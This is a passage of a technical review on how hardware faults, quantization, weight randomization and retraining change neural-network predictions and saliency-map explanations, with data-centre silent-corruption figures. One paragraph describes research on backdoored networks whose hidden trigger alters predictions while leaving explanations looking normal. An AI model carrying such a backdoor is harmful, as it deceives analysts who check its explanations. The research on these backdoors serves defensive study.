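Ranger is the best choice under weight flips, so an engineer who relied on the software campaign would install it. Under stuck-at faults, it is the worst choice, worse even than no protection.

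The results for MobileNetV2 are less trustworthy. Esposito and colleagues say in the body of the paper that software injection favours Swap ReLU6 and instruction-level injection favours Adaptive Clipper, but they say the reverse in their conclusion. In both accounts, the ranking changes with the level of injection. They also list two fault-free accuracies for the network with Adaptive Clipper, 76.40% at one level and 84.13% at the other, although the level of injection can't affect a run without faults. The second figure is identical to ResNet18's and may be a copying error.

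Buccellato and colleagues compared faults injected in software with faults injected in a real device, the Kria KV260 board. Its chip contains a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose configuration memory determines how its circuits are wired. A flipped bit in that memory can rewire the circuit until someone reloads the configuration, so it acts like a permanent fault. The team ran 14 image networks on an AMD accelerator on the board and injected 5,000 faults per network. In software, they flipped weight bits and, in a separate campaign, fixed one bit of a layer's outputs at 1.

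| Outcome | Board | Software, weights | Software, layer outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 86.07% | 0.13% | 22.76% |
| Low degradation | 0.28% | 50.14% | 58.02% |
| Medium degradation | 5.92% | 24.51% | 12.68% |
| Strong degradation | 6.61% | 25.22% | 6.54% |
| Timeout | 1.12% | 0% | 0% |

Buccellato and colleagues conclude that injecting faults in software underestimates their impact. The table supports this only for faults that had some visible effect. Among these, 47% of faults on the board caused strong degradation, compared with 25% of weight flips and 8% of faults in layer outputs. Among all faults, weight flips caused strong degradation almost four times as often as faults on the board. Most faults on the board had no effect, partly because many configuration bits control no active logic.

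More than half of the software faults changed only confidences, the outcome that matters most for explanations, but only about one in 360 faults on the board did. The level of injection may explain this difference, but so may the number format, since the board computed with 8-bit integers and the software with 32-bit floating-point numbers. A tiny error in a 32-bit weight can alter the last digits of a confidence, whereas rounding to 8 bits removes many small errors.

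Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *ENFOR-SA*, avoided this problem by using 8-bit networks at both levels. Their tool simulates the circuit of a systolic array only for the small block of a matrix multiplication in which the fault occurs, and runs everything else in ordinary software. Injection was therefore only 6% slower on average than in a purely software campaign. They injected nearly 42 million transient faults into ten image networks and counted a fault as critical if it changed the top class. On average, 2.98% of the faults injected in software were critical, compared with 0.55% of those injected in the circuit.

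The gap between software injection and circuit simulation was much wider for some networks than for others. DeiT-T, a small vision transformer, had a critical fault rate of 9.95% with software injection and 0.91% in the circuit simulation. For MobileNetV2, the rates were 2.67% and 1.00%. DeiT-T therefore appears far more vulnerable than MobileNetV2 under software injection, but slightly less vulnerable in the circuit simulation.

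The circuit simulation also covers faults that have no counterpart in the stored weights. Each unit of the array has a control bit that determines when the unit passes on its accumulated result. If a fault sets this bit at the wrong time, the unit takes a value from the unit above, and the error spreads down the rest of the column. In ResNet50, control faults in the top row changed the predicted class in about 0.8% to 1.1% of cases, and those in the bottom row did so in about 0.4% to 0.5%.

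Software injection overestimated critical faults in ENFOR-SA and underestimated them in the study by Esposito and colleagues, where it produced at most 10% critical faults and instruction-level injection produced up to 31%. The results probably differ because a permanent fault in a register can corrupt every instruction that uses that register, while a transient fault in an array lasts only a moment and may hit a number that the array then multiplies by zero. No single correction factor would convert software results into hardware results, and for explanations it isn't even known whether software injection overestimates or underestimates the effect of faults.

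### How many faults a campaign needs

Few campaigns can test every fault. The third layer of the small digit network that Ruospo and colleagues tested has 205,520,896 possible stuck-at faults, so they drew a random sample. Suppose a share $p$ of all faults has some effect, and a team tests $n$ faults drawn at random. The share it observes has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and in 95% of samples it lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true share. Calling this margin $e$ and solving for $n$ gives

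$$e = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

The team doesn't know $p$ in advance, so it assumes 0.5, the value that requires the largest sample. For a margin of one percentage point,

$$n = \frac{3.8416 \times 0.25}{0.0001} = 9{,}604$$

If the list contains only $N$ faults, the sample can be slightly smaller:

$$n_N = \frac{N}{1 + \dfrac{e^2 (N-1)}{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}}$$

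The first layer of the digit network has 153,600 possible faults and requires a sample of 9,039, while the third layer has over a thousand times as many and requires the full 9,604. The size of the network therefore has little effect on the number of faults to inject, unless the team wants a separate estimate for each layer, as Ruospo and colleagues did.

Testing 9,604 faults on 100 images requires 960,400 predictions with a fault present. An explainer that runs the model 1,000 times per image raises this to about 960 million runs. The digit network took about 47 milliseconds per image on the server that Ruospo and colleagues used. At that speed, with runs done one after another, the predictions would take 12.5 hours and the explanations about 17 months.

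On the Kria board, setting up each fault took about 9.6 seconds, and inference took 0.9 seconds. Each fault needs to be set up only once, regardless of the number of runs. With 1,000 times as much inference per fault, a campaign of 5,000 faults on one network would take about 53 days instead of about 15 hours.

The amount of computation required doesn't fully explain why nobody seems to have done the experiment. Grad-CAM and gradient × input need only one forward and one backward pass, so using them would take only a few times as much computation as an ordinary fault-injection campaign. A team could also skip half of the possible stuck-at faults in weights, because each bit can be stuck at 0 or at 1, and one of these is the value it already holds.

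If the team wants only the average rate of shifts, it can save more time by drawing 9,604 random pairs, each of one fault and one image, instead of testing every fault on all 100 images. The margin is still one percentage point, and the explainer needs 9.6 million runs, or about five days at the speed of the digit network. But testing a single image per fault reveals little about which faults are the worst.

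A sample of 9,604 faults can still be too small to study one outcome class. To estimate, with the same margin of error, how often faults that change only confidences also shift the explanation, the team needs 9,604 such faults. At the 0.28% rate found on the Kria board, collecting them would take about 3.4 million injections.

### What prediction-only campaigns leave unknown

Fault-injection researchers still mostly measure the damage to predictions. *RAPID-DNN* (October 2026) reviews earlier campaigns by how much inference degraded and how strongly this depended on the layer and the number format. A fault that seems harmless by these measures may still have changed the explanation.

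It is hard to estimate from the published counts how many faults change an explanation without changing the top class. ENFOR-SA, which RE-TRUSTING helped fund, records only whether the top class changed. The 99.45% of its circuit faults that left the top class unchanged include some that had no effect on any number and others that altered class probabilities or the network's internal values.

One of its side results suggests that the second group is large. In ResNet50, between 37% and 72% of the faults in the registers that hold weights changed a layer's output, depending on the register's position in the array, but only 0.34% of all the circuit faults changed the predicted class. The two figures cover different sets of signals, but the gap is so wide that a large share of the weight faults almost certainly altered internal values without altering the class. Grad-CAM and LRP compute their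 heatmaps from such values, but later layers may have removed some of the errors, and others may have been too small to change a heatmap visibly.

In the Kria campaign, a fault counted as masked if none of 500 photographs changed class or confidence. This is much stronger evidence than one unchanged photograph, but the 500 didn't include the altered copies that LIME and Kernel SHAP rely on, so a masked fault might still change their explanations. A flipped configuration bit that controls nothing can't affect an explanation, but the published figures don't show how many masked faults were of that kind.

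Judging a protection only by its effect on predictions can also make it look better than it is for users of heatmaps. Esposito and colleagues report that, with faults in the arithmetic units, Adaptive Clipper made critical faults in MobileNetV2 rarer (down 29.43%), but it also made masked faults rarer (down 37.70%) and safe faults more common (up 39.10%). These changes don't balance as shares of one total should, so only their direction is usable. If the direction is right, the protected network gives fewer wrong answers, but more of its faults change the output numbers without changing the answer.

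The tools for a first measurement already exist. ENFOR-SA is public and works with networks written in PyTorch, a widely used programming library. LIME and Kernel SHAP need only the network's outputs, so a team could run either one on top of ENFOR-SA and choose whether the transient fault hits the original prediction or one of the explainer's runs. Gradient methods would be harder to add because 8-bit networks built for inference don't normally provide a backward pass. A team could test those methods by injecting faults into the weights of an ordinary 32-bit network, but faults injected at the software level are less realistic.

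## Experiments that alter weights or arithmetic without a hardware fault

Nobody seems to have measured how hardware faults change attributions, but many researchers have compared explanations before and after changing a network's weights or arithmetic for other reasons. They have compressed the weights, used less precise arithmetic, overwritten weights with random values to test an explanation method, or retrained a network so that its explanations mislead. A fault also changes weights or the results of arithmetic, so these experiments are indirect evidence. The evidence is stronger when the change closely resembles a fault.

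### Storing weights with fewer bits

Quantization converts weights from 32-bit floating point to short integers, so that a network fits on a small device and uses less power. Eight bits allow 256 values and four bits only 16. Plain rounding moves each weight by at most half the gap between neighbouring values, which is about 0.2% of the full range with eight bits and 3.3% with four.

In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026) compared the explanations of five image networks before and after quantization. They trained each network further on two small tasks, telling pizza from steak (1,250 photographs) and telling two kinds of vehicle apart (1,000 photographs). They then quantized the weights, choosing integers that keep each layer's output close to the original. The table shows the average correlation between the original network's heatmap and the quantized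 network's, where 1 means the two maps have the same pattern and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Network | Grad-CAM, 8 bits | Grad-CAM, 4 bits | LIME, 8 bits | LIME, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| VGG19 | 0.982 | 0.958 | 0.963 | 0.831 |
| ResNet18 | 0.878 | 0.715 | 0.825 | 0.556 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 | 0.748 | 0.384 | 0.284 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 | 0.593 | 0.228 | 0.109 |

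Rabbi and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as marginal, but LIME's explanations of EfficientNet-B0 became almost unrelated to the originals. They also measured the Jaccard overlap between the most important 20% of pixels in each pair of maps. EfficientNet-B0 scored 0.143 with eight-bit quantization and 0.128 with four-bit, barely better than the score of about 0.11 expected from two random sets. They cite earlier work by Kerkouri and colleagues, who also found EfficientNet-B0 highly sensitive using a different kind of quantization.

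These averages include pictures whose predicted class changed, so they don't show what happens when the prediction stays the same. Rabbi and colleagues looked separately at the pictures that only the quantized network got wrong. For these, the average Grad-CAM correlation was negative for every network, between −0.63 and −0.05 with eight bits. They conclude that the quantized network made its mistakes by relying on different parts of the picture. But the two maps might disagree simply because they explain opposite answers, if each one explains the class that its own network chose. In a task with two classes, whatever counts towards pizza tends to count against steak, so such maps would probably disagree even if both networks used the picture in the same way.

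The published results include no separate figure for pictures that kept their class. But for EfficientNet-B0 with eight bits, LIME's correlations had a mean of 0.228 and a standard deviation of 0.128, so at most 7% of the pictures can have had a correlation of 0.7 or more, whatever the shape of the distribution. The network lost only a little accuracy, which makes it very unlikely that it changed its answer on most of the pictures. LIME's explanation therefore very likely changed for many pictures whose class stayed the same.

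Some of that change could be re-run noise, which Rabbi and colleagues don't report. The correlation of 0.987 for DenseNet161 suggests that the noise was small for that network, but it could be larger for EfficientNet-B0.

The averages for the stable networks can also hide large changes in a few maps. With eight bits, DenseNet161's Grad-CAM correlations had a mean of 0.977 but a standard deviation of 0.147, which is too large if every map changed only slightly. These figures would fit a set in which about 98% of the maps stayed the same and the other 2% lost nearly all resemblance to the originals. Those 2% may belong to the pictures whose predicted class changed, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

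### Were the changed explanations wrong?

Rabbi and colleagues tested whether each map was faithful to its own network by blacking out the regions the map ranked highest and recording how fast the network's confidence fell. They also started from a blurred picture, restored the same regions and recorded how fast the confidence rose. A large gap between the two results means the map identified regions the network used.

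For Grad-CAM on EfficientNet-B0, the gap was 0.243 before quantization, 0.309 with eight bits and 0.291 with four. By this measure, the new maps described the quantized network at least as well as the old maps described the original. LIME's explanations of MobileNetV2 were poor before quantization, with a gap of only 0.056, but the gap rose to 0.153 with eight bits. A low correlation with the original map therefore does not prove that the new explanation is worse.

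Rabbi and colleagues infer that quantization does not noticeably change the features behind the original predictions. The test can't support this because it checks each map only against its own network. Two networks can get equally good results with maps that highlight different regions, and the overlap figures suggest this happened with EfficientNet-B0.

A fault in a stored weight could likewise change an explanation a lot while the explanation still describes the faulty model correctly. But quantization is a gentler change than most faults, because it moves nearly every weight only a little, and this method sets the new values to keep the layers' outputs steady. A worn memory cell changes one weight, sometimes by half the range, and nothing compensates for the change.

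The quantization results matter more directly for comparing explanations across machines. Suppose the eye clinic's device runs an 8-bit network and an engineer checks its heatmaps against those from a server that runs the 32-bit original. If the network is EfficientNet-B0 and the explainer is LIME, the two explanations could have a correlation of about 0.2 even if neither machine is faulty. To avoid mistaking the effect of quantization for a fault, the engineer needs a reference from the same quantized network.

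### Where the error enters the network

Chung, Kim and Choi (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Quantization on Model Explainability*, asked which layers affect explanations most when quantized. They converted the weights of three networks (VGG-16, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2) to four bits one layer after another, starting from the input. After each step, they compared the attributions for 500 ImageNet photographs with those of the original network. They also measured the root-mean-square error in the neurons' outputs.

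The size of this error did not predict the damage to the explanations. In ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, the error grew most in the deep layers, but the early layers had a disproportionate effect on the heatmaps. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) was the most robust of the three methods tested, ahead of Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients. Chung and colleagues present these results only as curves and example maps, so the size of the differences is hard to judge. They also don't separate images whose predicted class changed from those whose class stayed the same, and with 1,000 possible classes and four-bit weights, many may have changed.

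Another problem is that the early layers were always quantized first, when the heatmaps were still intact. The heatmaps had already changed by the time the deep layers were quantized, so further errors may have had less effect on their similarity to the originals. Quantizing one layer at a time, with all the others intact, would show whether the early layers matter more.

If they do, a fault-injection team shouldn't measure the size of the error in a layer's output instead of computing the explanation, because a small error near the input could distort a heatmap more than a large one near the output. But Chung and colleagues changed every weight in a layer, so their results can't show which single weights are dangerous.

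### Errors in the explainer's own arithmetic

*ApproXAI* (Siddique, Khalil and Hoque, 2025) puts errors into the explainer, whereas the quantization studies ran the explainer correctly on an altered model. To reduce the energy that explanations use on small devices, it replaces exact multiplications with an approximate multiplier that has 11 levels of precision. A solver picks the level that meets targets for quality and energy.

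They applied this to Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and model distillation, which explains a network by fitting a simpler model to its outputs. In their published algorithms, the approximate multiplier works on the model's outputs after the model has run. For Shapley values, for example, it multiplies each change in the output by the weight of the corresponding feature set. The approximation can therefore change the explanation but not the prediction. This resembles a hardware fault that occurs after the last model run.

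Power consumption fell by nearly half on each type of processor, while running time stayed about the same. The figures for Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) come from a simulated circuit, and those for GPUs are estimates based on the multiplier alone.

What the saving cost in quality is much less clear. Siddique and colleagues say that accuracy remained comparable, but the accuracies they list are for classification, which an error in the explainer doesn't affect. For the explanations themselves, they offer examples. One is an attribution over five clock cycles of a malware program, computed with exact and with approximate arithmetic:

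| Cycle | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 0.012 | 0.215 | 0.093 | 0.779 | 0.001 |
| Second version | 0.010 | 0.222 | 0.100 | 0.650 | 0.020 |

The paper states that the order of importance stayed the same, but C1 and C5 swapped places. The swap hardly matters to an analyst, since both scores are close to zero and the cosine similarity between the two versions is 0.997. The paper also states that C2 has the highest weight, but C4's weight is about three times as large as C2's in both versions.

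Their example for Integrated Gradients is harder to interpret. They show heatmaps of one photograph at five levels of precision, each with a correlation score. The scores are all practically zero, ranging from −0.005 to 0.025. Even the highest level, which they describe as accurate as an ordinary 32-bit multiplier, scores only 0.025, so the scores can't show how much approximate arithmetic degrades the heatmaps. By eye, they judged level 1 accurate, level 2 too weak, level 4 misleading and level 6 good, so more precision did not steadily give better maps.

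An approximate multiplier, like a permanently defective one, always gives the same wrong product for the same two numbers. However, its errors are small by design and occur throughout the calculation, whereas a stuck high-order bit in an ordinary multiplier can make some products wildly wrong and leave others correct. Siddique and colleagues show that engineers will accept some error in an explanation to save energy, but they don't show how much error would make the explanation unreliable.

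### Replacing weights with random numbers

In the best-known experiment on altered weights, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested explanation methods. They reasoned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an explanation of a trained network should change if the network loses what it has learned. They replaced the weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the saliency maps at each stage with the originals. In a second version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others intact.

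The plain gradient changed, as it should. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through each ReLU, produced nearly the same map no matter how many layers were random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector.

Other methods gave mixed results. Adebayo and colleagues could still make out the bird from a photograph in the Integrated Gradients and gradient × input maps after randomizing several blocks of layers. Both methods multiply by the input, so the picture stays visible whatever the weights are. The signs of the scores became random almost immediately. The rank correlation with the original map dropped to about zero when signs were included but stayed high for absolute values. Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM among the methods that passed, but by the structural similarity index (SSIM), its maps for one large network stayed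 about as close to the originals as those of Guided Backpropagation.

A specialist who looks only at the shape of a heatmap could therefore miss the destruction of a whole layer, so a familiar-looking heatmap is poor evidence that the weights are intact. Much saliency software also shows absolute values, which hide the positive and negative signs that were the clearest symptom of the damage.

The test has since drawn a lot of criticism, mostly of the conclusions people drew from it about particular methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) concludes that a failed test doesn't prove a method is insensitive to weights in general, because the method may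 fail only for some combinations of network and task.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* raises a deeper objection, which is that randomizing the upper layers leaves part of the model unchanged. Write the network as

$$f(x) = g(\varphi(x))$$

where $\varphi$ is the lower part, still intact, and $g$ is the upper part with random weights. If $\varphi$ doesn't respond to some feature, such as a patch of plain water behind a boat, then $f$ can't respond to it either, whatever $g$ does. A faithful explanation must give that feature a score near zero both before and after. Some similarity between the maps is therefore correct. In networks such as ResNet, skip connections also carry signals around a randomized layer, and the scores for the 1,000 classes stayed noticeably correlated with the original ones.

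The same work compared the randomization test with one that measures how the output changes when parts of the picture are covered. Guided Backpropagation and several variants of LRP did better on the second test than the plain gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, even though their explanations change less when the weights are randomized. An explainer chosen because it reacts strongly to damaged weights could therefore be a noisier one.

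The equation also applies to faults. A fault in a stored weight of an upper layer can only change how much the network relies on the features that the layers below pass on. It can't make the network respond to something those layers ignore. A fault in an early layer isn't limited in this way, which would fit the pattern that Chung and colleagues found.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later repeated the randomization test and found that all methods that leave the gradients unmodified were sensitive to randomization. It also tracked two measures of explanation quality. Infidelity, which rises when an attribution stops matching the model's behaviour, increased sharply from the second or third randomized layer. Max-sensitivity, which measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, hardly moved. An engineer who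 monitored only max-sensitivity might therefore not notice that the weights were ruined. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses the original procedure to check a new kind of network.

Randomization is far more drastic than a typical fault because it replaces thousands or millions of weights at once and destroys the network's accuracy. Changed maps in this test therefore don't imply changed maps after a single bit flip. If a method gives nearly the same map after every weight in a layer has changed, one wrong weight in that layer probably won't alter the map much either. This second inference is a little safer, but it fails for a flipped exponent bit, which can produce a weight of $10^{38}$. Random initial weights are small, so the test never includes a weight that large.

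### Small random errors in every weight

*NoiseGrad* (Bykov, Hedström and colleagues, 2021) used much milder damage to improve explanations. It multiplies every weight by its own random factor, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1, and computes an attribution on the resulting network. It repeats this about ten times with fresh noise and averages the attributions.

To set the amount of noise $\sigma$, they recommend a small loss of accuracy. They measure the loss relative to the distance between the original accuracy and guessing:

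$$\mathrm{AD}(\sigma) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{ACC}(\sigma) - \mathrm{ACC}(\infty)}{\mathrm{ACC}(0) - \mathrm{ACC}(\infty)}$$

Here $\mathrm{ACC}(0)$ is the accuracy without noise and $\mathrm{ACC}(\infty)$ is the accuracy of guessing. The target for $\mathrm{AD}$ is about 5%. For example, if a network is 90% accurate on ten equally common classes, where guessing is 10% accurate, the noise should lower its accuracy to about 86%.

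Bykov and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits pasted onto unrelated photographs, so they knew where the evidence for each class was. The averaged maps concentrated better on the digit than the plain gradient did (0.835 against 0.732) and changed less when the input changed slightly (0.022 against 0.076). A faithfulness score rose only from 0.341 to 0.364, a small gain compared with its standard deviation of about 0.15.

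The scores measure an average of the maps from many noisy networks, in which errors that point in different directions partly cancel. They don't measure how far the map from any single noisy network was from the original, so they don't show that an individual network's explanations tolerate random errors in the weights. A device with a permanent fault is a single altered network. Running the explainer on it ten times repeats the same error, and averaging the results doesn't remove it.

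The noise multiplies a weight by a factor close to 1, so it changes the weight in proportion to its value and seldom reverses its sign, whereas a bit flip can reverse the sign or make the weight enormous.

### Retraining a network to change its explanations

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, showed how far explanations can move while accuracy barely does. They retrained three image networks with two goals at once, to classify correctly and to produce misleading heatmaps. The training minimised

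$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_C + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_F$$

where $\mathcal{L}_C$ is the ordinary classification error, $\mathcal{L}_F$ measures how far the heatmaps are from what the manipulator wants, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. In one variant, the manipulator wants low scores for the pixels that originally ranked highest. The results for Grad-CAM were as follows.

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Heatmaps that met the goal |
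|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 72.1% | 96.0% |
| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 74.7% | 99.9% |
| DenseNet121 | 74.4% | 73.1% | 98.3% |

Heo and colleagues counted successes on 10,000 photographs that the retraining hadn't used, with thresholds they chose. Accuracy fell by between 0.2 and 3.1 percentage points across all the variants. The hardest goal was to swap the explanations of an elephant and a fire truck in pictures that contained both. This worked in about 95% of cases for VGG19 when they targeted LRP, but in almost none for DenseNet121.

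These overall accuracies don't show how many individual pictures kept their class. But with a loss of only 0.3 points and a success rate of 96%, changed predictions are unlikely to be the main cause. The theorem by Anders and colleagues helps explain why such networks can exist, because the outputs on realistic data don't determine the gradients in most other directions.

The explanations of one of these manipulated networks were wrong about the network itself, unlike those of the quantized networks. Heo and colleagues removed pixels from 10,000 pictures in the order given by each heatmap and measured how the prediction worsened. For the manipulated DenseNet121, the original network's heatmaps identified the important pixels almost as well as they had for the original network. The manipulated network's own heatmaps did worse than a random order. The manipulated network still used the same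 parts of the picture, but its Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted other parts.

A heatmap computed under a permanent fault may not correctly describe even the faulty model. Grad-CAM ran correctly on the manipulated DenseNet121, yet its heatmaps misrepresented that model. An explanation method that works well on trained weights may not work on altered ones, so a team would have to test the method's faithfulness again with the fault present.

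Heo and colleagues also added random noise to the weights of a manipulated ResNet50 to see whether this would undo the manipulation. As the noise grew, the manipulated network's accuracy fell much as the original's did, and the misleading heatmaps mostly persisted, so the manipulation doesn't rely on a few precisely tuned weights. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, was harder to manipulate. Making its maps clearly misleading lowered top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures with the correct class among the network's five best guesses, by about 10%.

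Later work combined such changes with backdoors, which make a network misbehave only when the input contains a particular mark. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, demonstrated three kinds of backdoor. The mark can change only the explanation, change the prediction and point the explanation at something harmless, or change the prediction and leave the explanation as it was. In the last case, an analyst who checked the heatmap would see nothing wrong.

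Researchers optimised all these changes for a purpose, and retraining can adjust millions of weights together, whereas a random bit flip changes one. Heo and colleagues' success rates of 96% or more therefore don't indicate how often hardware faults make explanations misleading, but they do show that an accurate network can still give misleading explanations.

### How these changes compare with faults

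The experiments differ from a bit flip in how many weights change, by how much, and why.

| Change | Weights affected | Change in each weight | What determines the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Nearly all | Small | An attempt to preserve outputs |
| Approximate explainer | None | None, but products are slightly wrong | A balance of energy and quality |
| Randomization | One or more whole layers | About as large as the weights | Chance |
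| NoiseGrad | All | In proportion to the weight | Chance, within an accuracy target |
| Retraining | Up to all | Whatever training finds | The manipulator's goal |
| Single bit flip | One | Negligible to enormous | The position of the bit |

It isn't obvious which of these changes is the largest. Take a million 8-bit weights and measure changes in steps of the integer scale. Plain rounding shifts each weight by up to half a step, with a standard deviation of about 0.29. The straight-line distance between the old and new sets of weights is then about

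$$0.29 \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 290 \text{ steps}$$

A flipped sign bit moves one weight by 128 steps and leaves the rest unchanged, so rounding is the larger change by this measure. But the flip changes that one weight by 256 times the most that rounding changes any weight.

Rounding disturbs every neuron slightly, whereas a sign flip in one weight disturbs one neuron badly and affects others only through that neuron. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs that all equal 1. If the rounding errors in its weights are independent, they mostly cancel, and the sum is typically wrong by $0.29 \times \sqrt{1{,}000}$, or about 9 steps. A sign flip in one of those weights makes the sum wrong by 128 steps. A heatmap could change a lot under one kind of error and barely change under the other.

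For this reason, Rabbi and colleagues' ranking of networks shouldn't guide a choice of hardware protection. EfficientNet-B0 was the most fragile under quantization, but it may not be under bit flips. Even in fault-injection experiments, such as those of Tonetto and colleagues, the ranking changed with the level of injection, and rounding errors differ from faults more than those levels differ from each other.

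There is better evidence that a permanent fault in stored weights *could* change an explanation without changing the prediction in a real network. The two-feature model showed this with arithmetic, but the size and redundancy of real networks might have protected them. The quantized EfficientNet-B0 and the retrained networks show that size and redundancy don't always protect them. It is still unknown whether one wrong weight would be enough to change only the explanation, and how often it would be.

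These experiments provide less evidence about transient faults. Quantization, randomization and retraining all produce lasting new weights that both the prediction and the explainer use. None of them simulates a fault that affects the prediction but is gone when the explainer runs, or one that corrupts one run in a thousand. The approximate explainer comes closest because it leaves the prediction unchanged, but its errors affect the whole calculation and its published quality scores are uninformative.

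Rabbi and colleagues' experiment would give direct evidence on stored-weight faults with a small change to its design. Instead of comparing the 32-bit original with the 8-bit network, the team would compare the 8-bit network with a copy that has one flipped bit. They could keep Grad-CAM, LIME and the test that blacks out important regions, and would only need to add the controls for re-run noise and changed predictions.

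## Faults observed in deployed hardware

Whether the eye clinic should worry about hardware faults depends on how often ordinary machines produce wrong results without an error message. The best figures come from companies that run very large data centres, where even rare faults occur regularly.

### Defective chips in data centres

Meta began to see frequent silent data corruption in 2016. Its paper *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a case in which a processor's silent errors left rows missing from a database. Meta (2025) reports about one silent data corruption fault per thousand devices, compared with an earlier figure of one per million for radiation-induced bit flips. Meta does not give the size of its fleet or the period, so these figures are only orders of magnitude.

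Meta looks for defective chips in three ways. It tests machines during maintenance, which covers the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days, and it runs much shorter tests alongside ordinary work. It also analyses software exceptions to see whether they cluster on one processor core. Meta says this method outperforms the tests by 41%. A defective chip that passes the tests and never causes an exception is not counted.

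Google's figures are similar. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* that manufacturing defects missed by the makers' tests affect about 5,000 chips per million over their lifetime, at least ten times the industry's target. About 1,000 chips per million corrupt data silently. Across 11 types of machine, the rate of silent corruption ranged from 318 to 1,857 chips per million. They call these figures lower bounds because their tests aren't thorough enough to find every such chip.

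They also checked 1% of the running time of thousands of training jobs on AI accelerators known to be defective. The median error rate was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 1,100 hours (45 days).

According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training its large language model Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, and Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. The web page *Silent data corruption* notes that Google doesn't explain exactly how it detected these events or whether it caught them all.

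*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checked the arithmetic during training at ByteDance. The software compares checksums, compares the results of calculations that training performs twice anyway, and confirms each suspected error before reporting it. Most of the corruptions it found had set off no alarm in the training software.

| Source | Machines | Detection | Result |
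|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Meta's fleet, size not given | Tests and analysis of exceptions | About 1 fault per 1,000 devices |
| Mitra and colleagues | Google's fleet, size not given | Tests, crash records and checks in software | About 1 corrupting chip per 1,000 |
| *LLM-PRISM*, on Llama 3 | 16,000 GPUs for 54 days | Interrupted training | 6 interruptions |
| Lei and colleagues | 35 million GPU-hours | Continuous checks during training | 18 incidents, 13 faulty GPUs |

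The Llama 3 training run had six corruptions in about 20.7 million GPU-hours, or one per 3.5 million. ByteDance found one per 1.9 million. Meta's lower rate makes sense if most corruptions don't interrupt training, but with only six events it could also be chance.

### Why the counts are probably too low

All these figures count only detected corruption. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's data centres and reports that standard stress tests miss more than 60% of such devices. Lei and colleagues, also writing about ByteDance, say that diagnostic tools find about 70%, which would mean they miss only about 30%. The two teams may be describing different tests or different sets of GPUs. Either way, a miss rate can count only the missed GPUs that another method eventually found.

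The tests miss faulty chips because a permanent defect doesn't always produce an error. Lei and colleagues classed every fault they detected as permanent, yet when they repeated one small training job 50 times on a GPU known to be faulty, only one run went wrong. The fault was in a matrix multiplication and appeared only for numbers in certain ranges. When the correct result was a large negative number, the GPU sometimes returned a value near zero, a large positive number or infinity. Similarly, the makers couldn't reproduce the fault in 36% of the chips that Google sent back for analysis.

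Testing a chip on delivery isn't enough. Only 25% of the corruption cases that Zheng and colleagues tracked were found before deployment, and 40% appeared about a year after it. They attribute this to gradual degradation from heavy use. Mitra and colleagues attribute it to manufacturing defects, some of which show up only after the chip has been in use. For one type of server, Google found just 12% of the defective machines before deploying them.

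### Radiation tests and what they mean for normal use

Radiation at ground level is too rare for researchers to measure its effects on a few chips in a reasonable time, so they put the chips in a particle beam. *Single Event Effects Assessment of UltraScale+ MPSoC Systems under Atmospheric Radiation* (2023) reports such a test on a reprogrammable chip running ResNet-50, a neural network that classifies images. The neutron beam at the ChipIr facility in England imitates the natural mix of neutron energies but is more than a billion times as intense.

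Of 5,985 runs, 2,964 were correct, 89 crashed, and 46 produced the wrong class. The remaining 2,886 produced the right class but had wrong numbers in the output. These prediction-preserving faults made up 98% of the silent corruptions, and a clinic that looked only at the grade would not have noticed them.

To convert such a result to normal use, researchers first divide the number of events $N$ by the fluence $\Phi$, the number of neutrons that crossed each square centimetre. This gives the cross section $\sigma$, which is the effective target area that the chip presents to neutrons. Multiplying it by the natural flux $\varphi$ gives the rate $\lambda$ to expect in use:

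$$\sigma = \frac{N}{\Phi}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma\,\varphi$$

For the runs with wrong numbers but the right class, the fluence was about 5.55 × 10¹⁰ neutrons per square centimetre, so

$$\sigma = \frac{2{,}886}{5.55 \times 10^{10}} \approx 5.2 \times 10^{-8}\ \text{cm}^2$$

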